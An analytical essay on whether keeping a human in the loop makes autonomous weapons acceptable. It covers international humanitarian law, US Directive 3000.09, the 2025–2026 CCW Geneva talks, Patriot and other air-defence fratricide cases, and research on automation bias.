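# Does keeping a human in the loop make autonomous weapons acceptable?

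## The claim and the objections it is meant to answer

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons are older than artificial intelligence and need not use it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, includes landmines, the guns that defend ships against missiles, and some loitering munitions. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find a target. Armed forces have so far mostly aimed autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching. The ICRC worries that armed forces are now loosening those limits while starting to use artificial intelligence to help choose targets.

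Governments, armed forces and companies tend to answer critics of autonomous weapons by saying that a human stays in control. Admiral Brad Cooper, who was leading the US war effort against Iran, said in a video of 11 March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). The defence company Helsing (2024) promised autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight" when it presented its HX-2 strike drone on 2 December 2024.

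Helsing was talking about the weapon itself, while Cooper was talking about software that sorts information for commanders. Software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the decision to attack to people is a decision-support system, which the ICRC does not class as an autonomous weapon. But Cooper and Helsing gave much the same assurance, based on much the same reasoning.

### One attack, step by step

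Military people describe the human's place in terms of a loop, the series of steps that ends in a strike. For example, a loitering drone searches for tanks along a stretch of front. Its camera picks up several warm shapes under some trees (detection). Software compares them with stored examples, labels them tanks (identification) and picks one (selection). The drone then gets the go-ahead (approval) and dives at the target (strike).

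With a human *in the loop*, the drone selects a target, then waits for an operator to look at the image and approve or refuse the attack. With a human *on the loop*, the drone attacks without waiting for approval, but the operator watches and can break off the dive. If this operator does nothing, the drone attacks the tank, whereas a drone with a human in the loop would still be waiting for approval. With the human *out of the loop* (some authors write "off the loop"), nobody approves or supervises the individual attacks after activation, and the operator may learn only afterwards what the drone hit.

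A human can be "in the loop" to different degrees. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini set out a scale of human control adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a person finds the target and starts the attack. At the next level, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. Below that, the program picks the target and a person only approves the choice. All three levels put a human in the loop, but a person who only approves a target does much less than one who finds it.

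Real weapons sit near the lower end of that range. The German defence journalist Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, reports that in the loitering munitions the German armed forces are trying out, the software does much of the target-finding by itself and the operator confirms the steps. If jamming cuts the data link, the drone flies the last stretch alone. The trade publication Calibre Defence reports that Helsing could technically let the HX-2's software decide to attack, but leaves the decision to people for ethical reasons.

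### Three rules and three objections

The debate turns on three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict.

- *Distinction*: attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. A gunner may fire on a tank, but not on the tractor behind it.
- *Proportionality*: the civilian harm that attackers expect must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. A commander who could destroy a single mortar only by bringing down a full apartment block would have to hold fire.
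- *Precautions in attack*: those who plan or decide on an attack must take constant care to spare civilians. If a bridge can wait until the market beside it has closed, the pilot waits.

The principle of distinction also protects some soldiers. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) warned that weapons that target people endanger the wounded, the sick and those who are surrendering. A soldier who raises his hands to surrender may look to a sensor much as he did while he was still fighting.

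The *compliance* objection is that autonomous weapons will break these rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that systems built with machine learning make odd and sometimes catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily catch. The ICRC adds a problem that has less to do with error rates. Whoever activates such a weapon doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike, and so must judge in advance whether every strike it might make is lawful. That may be feasible on open sea, but it is very hard in a town. Supporters of these weapons answer that machines can be faster and more precise than people and make fewer mistakes, as the Bundestag research service notes in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026). The force of the compliance objection will therefore depend partly on how good the machines become.

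The *accountability* objection is that nobody will answer for a wrongful attack. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe the case people have in mind, in which a weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, one that none of the humans who built, tested and deployed it chose. Holding someone criminally responsible is harder still, because a conviction for a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that everyone involved can plead that they had only a limited part in the decision or that the machine behaved unpredictably.

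According to the *dignity* objection, a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the victim as losing any chance to appeal to the humanity of someone on the other side. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

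### The argument

Spelled out, the assurance that a human stays in the loop is an argument:

1. A person decides each attack.
2. That person can judge whether the attack is lawful or unlawful.
3. Others can hold that person responsible for it.
4. Therefore the compliance, accountability and dignity objections fall.

The premise about judgement is meant to answer the compliance objection, and the premise about responsibility is meant to answer the accountability objection. The fact that a person decides at all is meant to answer the dignity objection. But people commit war crimes with ordinary weapons such as rifles, and someone who can judge an attack may judge it badly or not care. Even if every premise is granted, then, the argument can establish at most that the weapon is no worse than an ordinary one in the same hands.

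The premise that a person decides each attack can be true only if "attack" means something fairly small. An officer who releases a drone for six hours over forty square kilometres, with permission to hit any tank it finds, has made a decision about a mission rather than about each attack. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, foresaw that the word could be stretched this way and argued that a weapon must not go from one attack to the next without a human order. They also admitted that the law sets no clear limits on what counts as one attack. An attack may include several targets, and it is unsettled how close together they must be in space or time. With a human on the loop, the premise is false as stated, because the operator can only veto attacks.

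The premise about judgement requires more than a human who fires each shot. Horowitz and Scharre borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Asaro, in which someone sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. That person has no meaningful control over the attacks. To judge an attack, a person needs to know what the target is, what surrounds it and how the weapon behaves, and needs time to think. The person must also be willing to doubt the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence, and it can affect an operator who has all the right information on the screen.

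Holding the person responsible requires records of who approved what, and a court or a superior prepared to act on them. It also requires that the person could have known better. If the screen showed a tank and the operator had no way to tell it was a school bus, a court can either acquit, which reopens the accountability gap, or punish someone for the machine's mistake. Dignity also depends on judgement. A person who confirms whatever appears has decided to kill only in a formal sense, and it's hard to see why that is more respectful to the victim than leaving the decision to the machine. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise.

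### What would make the control real

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a British dispute over how much a promise of human control is worth. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, compared this pledge with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described going from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on them without human approval as "only a small technical step". It called this "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other principles.

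Article 36 replied to the ministry in *Killer Robots* (2013), released on 23 April, the day the group hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (*Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013). The group objected that the ministry treated proportionality as a problem that software might one day solve. It argued that nobody can state how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, so the law relies on people making a moral judgement each time.

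The group also saw that "human control" by itself rules out nothing, since somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. In a debate on 17 June 2013, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt repeated Astor's pledge and said of defensive systems with an automatic mode that there is "always a person involved in setting the parameters". By that standard, a landmine is also under human control, because a soldier chose where to bury it.

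Article 36 therefore demanded *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, and named three requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested, the aim of the mission and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

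The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before its meaning was settled. By 2014 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what the human was supposed to control. Five years later, Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than an empty box". US Directive 3000.09 and the drafts of the Geneva treaty talks use their own phrases, which allow the human's role to vary. Several authors have tried to define the requirement, but they disagree about how strict it should be.

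Moyes worked for Article 36, and his paper with Roff, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, builds on the group's demand. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; timely human action, with a chance to intervene in time; and accountability. Roff and Moyes place control at the tactical level, with whoever orders the particular attack, so a general's approval of the campaign doesn't count. They are surprisingly lenient on intervention, allowing "another system" to intervene where a weapon works faster than people can.

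Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, start from what soldiers already do. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and they see no reason to deny that the pilot is in control. They ask that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they have enough information to ensure the action is lawful, and that weapons be designed and tested, and operators trained, to keep the weapons under effective control. They reject the stricter standard proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of critics, which required full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off an attack quickly. They also accept supervised defensive systems, which at least 30 countries had by 2015, although nobody approves each shot. Even a catapult would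 fail the stricter standard, because its crew cannot call back a stone. That is a fair argument against requiring perfect knowledge, but it helps less with a drone that searches for hours, because the catapult's crew at least chose where to aim.

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for the human from the objections to autonomous weapons. The person has to be a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, someone the law can hold responsible for a breach, and a moral agent who makes the decision over life and death. They conclude that having a human in the loop is normally not enough if that person only approves the program's choice. By default, a person should find the target or choose among several. States would have to agree on the exceptions, such as approval alone for targets that people picked at the planning stage, or supervision with a veto for systems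 that defend against incoming rockets.

The Bundestag paper, which the research service completed on 6 November 2026, takes up the question directly: when does a human's part in the decision amount to effective and legally sufficient control over the use of force? It lists five criteria:

- information about the system and an understanding of it
- predictability
- monitoring
- effective power to intervene
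- attribution of responsibility

Yet it concluded, in a passage that Wiegold quotes, that the law does not specify which decisions a human must take part in, and that the results of an attack must comply with IHL whether a person or a machine decided on it. The ICRC, by contrast, holds that the rules presuppose human judgement about the particular context, which no one can delegate to a machine. If the German reading is right, a human in the loop is legally only a means to lawful attacks, and a good enough machine could carry them out without one. The dignity objection would then have to rest on ethics or on a new treaty.

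The paper also deals with weapons that lose their data link. It reports proposals to restrict such a weapon to one target that people identified beforehand, to let it operate only in a very small area and for a very short time, and to have it shut down or return when it reaches either limit. Under this approach, people can exercise much of their control before launch.

The proposals part ways over whether someone must be able to stop a weapon already in flight, and over whether each target needs its own approval. They have a core in common, which gives four conditions for testing any particular weapon or targeting system:

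1. The people who use it understand how it works and where it fails, and it behaves predictably enough for that understanding to be of use.
2. They have enough information about the target and its surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
3. They make a conscious decision, with the time and the real power to prevent an attack they judge to be wrong.
4. Someone identifiable answers for the result.

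## What US policy and the Geneva talks require of a human

US policy does not guarantee the argument's first premise, that a person decides each attack, although many people believe it does. The policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its central clause requires that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that the word was flexible because no single level of judgement suits every situation, and that judgement need not mean manual control of the weapon.

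The clause does not rule out a weapon that nobody supervises. Suppose a commander studies an area, finds no civilians in it and releases a drone to hunt tanks there for an hour. The commander has exercised judgement over the use of force, even though nobody will look at the individual tanks. The officials who review the weapon must decide whether that level of judgement is appropriate.

### The senior review

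For most autonomous weapons, the review has two stages, which may repeat:

1. *Before formal development*, three senior officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows human judgement and takes account of the risk to anything that is not a target. They also check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or ask the operator.
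2. *Before fielding*, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research, and the three must approve the weapon again. By then developers must have tested it under realistic conditions, operators must have training that explains its limits, and lawyers must have completed a legal review.
3. *After a substantial change* to the algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures, a weapon that no longer fits its earlier approval goes through both stages again.

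Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need the review. Software may find, identify and rank potential targets and guide the missile to its target, as long as the operator decides which to attack. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a drone ordered to destroy any T-72 it meets is autonomous and needs the review.

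The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

A developer can thus avoid the review by making an operator choose each target, as long as the weapon has no autonomous mode. The weapon must still comply with the central clause, undergo realistic testing, and have controls that trained operators readily understand. US policy therefore sets a standard, though a vague one, for the quality of a human's approval.

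### A common misreading

Even officers have misread the directive. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, replied in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that the directive contains no such requirement. Michael Horowitz, who had directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for the review, wrote in 2025 that the drafters left out the phrase "human in the loop" on purpose. Requiring a human in the loop for every attack would have ruled out the automatic mode of the guns that defend US ships against missiles.

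The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that acts "without further intervention by a human operator", but the 2023 version has only "an operator". The change matters little because, as *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, has long argued that requiring human judgement is too weak and that the standard should be meaningful human control. The commander of the tank-hunting drone, for example, may judge carefully before launch but then have no way to stop it.

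US officials can evidently write a human-in-the-loop requirement when they want one, because they did so for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

Since the directive permits autonomous weapons, a supplier that doesn't want its software used in them has to get the government to agree to that separately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, asked the government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

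On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. Both rulings concern the government's treatment of a supplier, so they do not change the rules on human oversight of weapons.

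### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The Geneva talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures by which states should ensure this:

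- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses what the law requires
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out autonomously
- safeguards against the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- use only within a defined perimeter and against military objects

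None of these measures requires anyone to approve an attack. A limit on the number of autonomous attacks even implies that the weapon may make several without approval. An officer could send out a drone to destroy up to five radars inside a ten-kilometre square before noon and still comply. Nobody would need to be able to call the drone back, because a self-destruct timer would satisfy the clause on deactivation.

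The draft is stricter about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A weapon still counts as one even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, so British ministers could no longer use Burt's 2013 argument to exclude it from the discussion.

The draft also asked states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible" automation bias. It named no measures for doing so, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target or a check on how often operators reject one.

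### The report of September 2026

The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Several governments resisted any wording that might imply constant control, according to the machine-generated transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland had suggested that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this contradicted the notion of autonomy and could not work in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds, leaving no time to intervene meaningfully.

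Israel's delegate objected even to the phrase "human judgment and control", because readers might take it to mean ongoing control of the weapon. He and the British delegate preferred "control and human judgment", which applies "human" only to judgment. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to apply "human" to both judgment and control.

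Despite the dispute over word order, there was some agreement. The ICRC's delegate told the United Nations meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. A person can do that by choosing an empty stretch of sea and a short time limit. So the ICRC, too, accepts that a weapon can be under sufficient control without anyone approving each shot.

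The group formally adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it a week later and said that it required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Italy's delegate added that people exercise this control and judgement "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh had warned during the negotiations that such wording must not let human involvement become merely remote or procedural. Türkiye, by contrast, stated for the record at the United Nations that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

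Much of the earlier draft did not survive. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the cuts:

- the references to design and development
- the reference to ethical considerations
- the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- the references to international law beyond IHL

The group blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. The Chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems. He told the United Nations meeting that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

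France's delegate welcomed the report but told the United Nations committee that limits on a system changing its own mission parameters were also missing. These cuts affect the first condition for real control, which is that the people who use a weapon understand how it behaves. A commander who approves a mission for one hour and one valley has little control if the software can change the mission afterwards.

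### Does approval take a weapon outside the definition?

Paragraph 25 of the report covers weapons capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Taken literally, this definition excludes a drone that cannot fire until an operator presses a button, because the operator intervenes in every attack. The definition sets no minimum for what the operator must know or how long the operator must look, so even Asaro's person in a room, who fires whenever a light bulb goes on, would count as intervening.

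The Chair's explanation narrows this gap. Before the adoption, he told the United Nations meeting that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, so a system's purpose and primary function don't matter. A drone with an automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous even if its operators always use the mode that waits for approval. It is less clear whether the definition covers a weapon such as Helsing's HX-2, which could attack by itself if its maker changed the software. One could argue that the HX-2 already has the capability, or that it would gain it only with the change.

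The Chair also explained that a weapon stays within the definition if people only set a category of targets and let the system pick among the objects in it. He distinguished this from people choosing a specific group themselves, such as a particular formation. The US directive draws a similar line between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

It is less clear whether the definition covers software that proposes targets. Aurel Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, notes that earlier drafts required the components of an autonomous weapon to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. The Chair maintained that the meaning was the same. Sari doubts this, and thinks separate sensors and analytical software might now count as parts of an autonomous weapon because they can feed information to one. Even on this broad reading, a combination of components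 that cannot strike without a person's approval does not engage targets "without intervention", so the programs that proposed targets in Gaza and Iran would fall outside the definition wherever a strike could not go ahead without that approval.

The reading therefore holds for weapons and targeting systems that really cannot attack without approval. The lawfulness of their attacks still depends on IHL, but the special rules for autonomous weapons do not apply to them. The people most exposed to automation bias are those who approve targets that a machine has proposed, yet the December clause covered only weapons that can attack without such approval. The clause could still help people who plan the use of those weapons or supervise them. The US directive is broader, because its standard of judgement also covers semi-autonomous weapons.

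### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States see less need for new rules. Russia's delegate told the United Nations committee in September that IHL applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He thought such weapons could reduce the harm of war. He called human control important for complying with IHL, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

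The US delegate praised the new paragraphs on control and judgement, and asked for more work on how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. The United States also voted against a UN resolution that set up talks on military AI for 2026, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

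Their case has some force. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution bind whoever launches a weapon, whatever technology it uses, and the ICRC itself bases the need for human control over a weapon's effects on those duties. But if every state chooses its own form of control, other states have little basis for objecting when they think it is too weak. Austria's delegate warned the same committee that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the application of the law.

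In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed going beyond existing law by adding a ban to the measures on human control. The ban would cover autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. It also fears that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

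A second proposal would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon might strike the bus after the soldiers have left, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object between launch and impact.

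These proposals allow for the limits of human control, since even a careful commander cannot foresee that a particular soldier will surrender. But the proposed ban would cover only weapons that meet the definition. It would not cover a drone that finds soldiers by itself and waits for an operator's click, so whether a soldier with raised hands is spared would again depend on how well the operator looks.

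### What the states decided in November

The states considered a treaty at the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. By September, 76 states had supported negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

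The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a critical account of what happened to it. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. During the week, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30.

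The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Any of the 128 parties can block a binding text. The mandate also leaves open whether the instrument will prohibit any weapon, and paragraph 25 still contains only a working definition. States can still propose that the instrument require approval of each attack, or that it leave the form of control to national armed forces.

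## Patriot missiles and attack drones: can an operator catch an error in time?

A rule that someone must approve each attack protects people from a machine's mistakes only if that person notices the mistake and acts in time. Air-defence crews have been trying to catch such mistakes for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems, and examines four systems that shot down airliners or friendly jets, including the US Army's Patriot.

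### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

A Patriot battery fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks an object, its software classifies the object by its flight path and other features, and a symbol appears on the operators' screen. A human is in the loop in semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in automatic mode. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

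Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to work at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its mind with the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step.

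In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

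The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found a string of causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
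- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Bode and Watts write that the Army used Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars, but according to the ministry, this crew itself decided to fire. The crew could have held fire, but it had no reason to doubt the symbol, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

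US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that they had crews put the launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The officer had either forgotten about the automatic mode or not known about it. In that mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire, and the system destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed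 its pilot.

Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it believed the officer had enough evidence to abort the Patriot missile after launch. Hawley argued that the reprimand was unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

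### Why trust was a reasonable habit and a fatal one

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, compared these errors with the volume of air traffic. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been for friendly aircraft.

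Two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been right nine times out of eleven. To catch the two errors, crews would have had to question all eleven alarms, including the nine from real missiles. None of those nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

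The board noted that a largely automatic protocol, run by operators who trust the software, suits heavy missile attacks but is a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also called for a fix to the identification system, whose failures the armed forces had already seen in many exercises. The Army Research Laboratory's review had reached a similar verdict, finding that the main human shortfall was a loss of effective control. *Not by widgets alone*, in the Armed Forces Journal, defines effective control as operators, not the automated system, having the final say on whether to shoot.

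Patriot crews now need specific authorisation from the Air Force to engage. In Hawley's view, this "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. Bode and Watts add that training became slightly longer but changed little in substance. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence uses lethal fire, but Hawley observes that crews can satisfy this with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

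Vigilance is hard to train for. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### When the machine is right and the crew is wrong

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis air-defence system worked as designed. It could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the crew had to judge, and they mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's instruments correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack.

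The Pentagon's investigation named combat stress as a probable factor. Bode and Watts point out that Aegis had a long-range radar to give its operators more time, but that the ship lost this advantage by sailing close to an airfield. The Navy then spent seven years on research that led to changes in the displays. Simply telling operators to be sceptical would not have prevented both disasters, because more trust in the instruments would have helped in 1988, whereas the crews in 2003 needed to trust the software less.

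Time was even shorter on 8 January 2020, when an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. According to the Iranian commander, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, tried to ask for permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. Requiring a superior's approval would have saved the airliner only if the operator also had to hold fire when nobody answered.

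### What experiments can say about automation bias

Psychologists have reproduced over-trust in the laboratory. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, while others had only the instruments. Those without the aid did better at monitoring. Students with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and some followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In a 2000 follow-up, the same researchers found less automation bias among participants they held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

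The engineer and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings applied such findings to military systems in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that people who have accepted a computer's solution tend to stop looking for evidence against it, and that time pressure can make this worse.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice described as coming from a person or from AI, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introduction to AI may be a poor safeguard. But the researchers did not randomly assign participants'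 knowledge of AI, so the pattern does not prove that more training would eliminate the bias.

The students at a flight simulator and the adults answering a survey were not under missile attack. Real operators also have training and months of experience with one machine, which could make them better or worse at spotting its errors. The experiments make it credible that human approval often fails as a check and that accountability helps. They do not show how many more errors a trained crew would catch with another minute or a clearer screen. The Tornado inquiry comes closer to showing whether more time would help, but it covers only one case.

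### Drones that leave the operator behind

A drone pilot in Ukraine usually has more time to catch an error than a Patriot crew, but jamming may cut the pilot's connection to the drone. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) listed jamming as one reason both armies wanted drones guided by AI, along with faster decisions and less dependence on human operators. Pilots have also become prime targets.

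The usual response to jamming is to let the drone fly only the last stretch alone, after a pilot has picked the target. A human is then in the loop, but if a family car pulls up beside the target after the link has failed, nobody can call the drone off. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot connected despite jamming, so whether the pilot loses control depends partly on which design is chosen.

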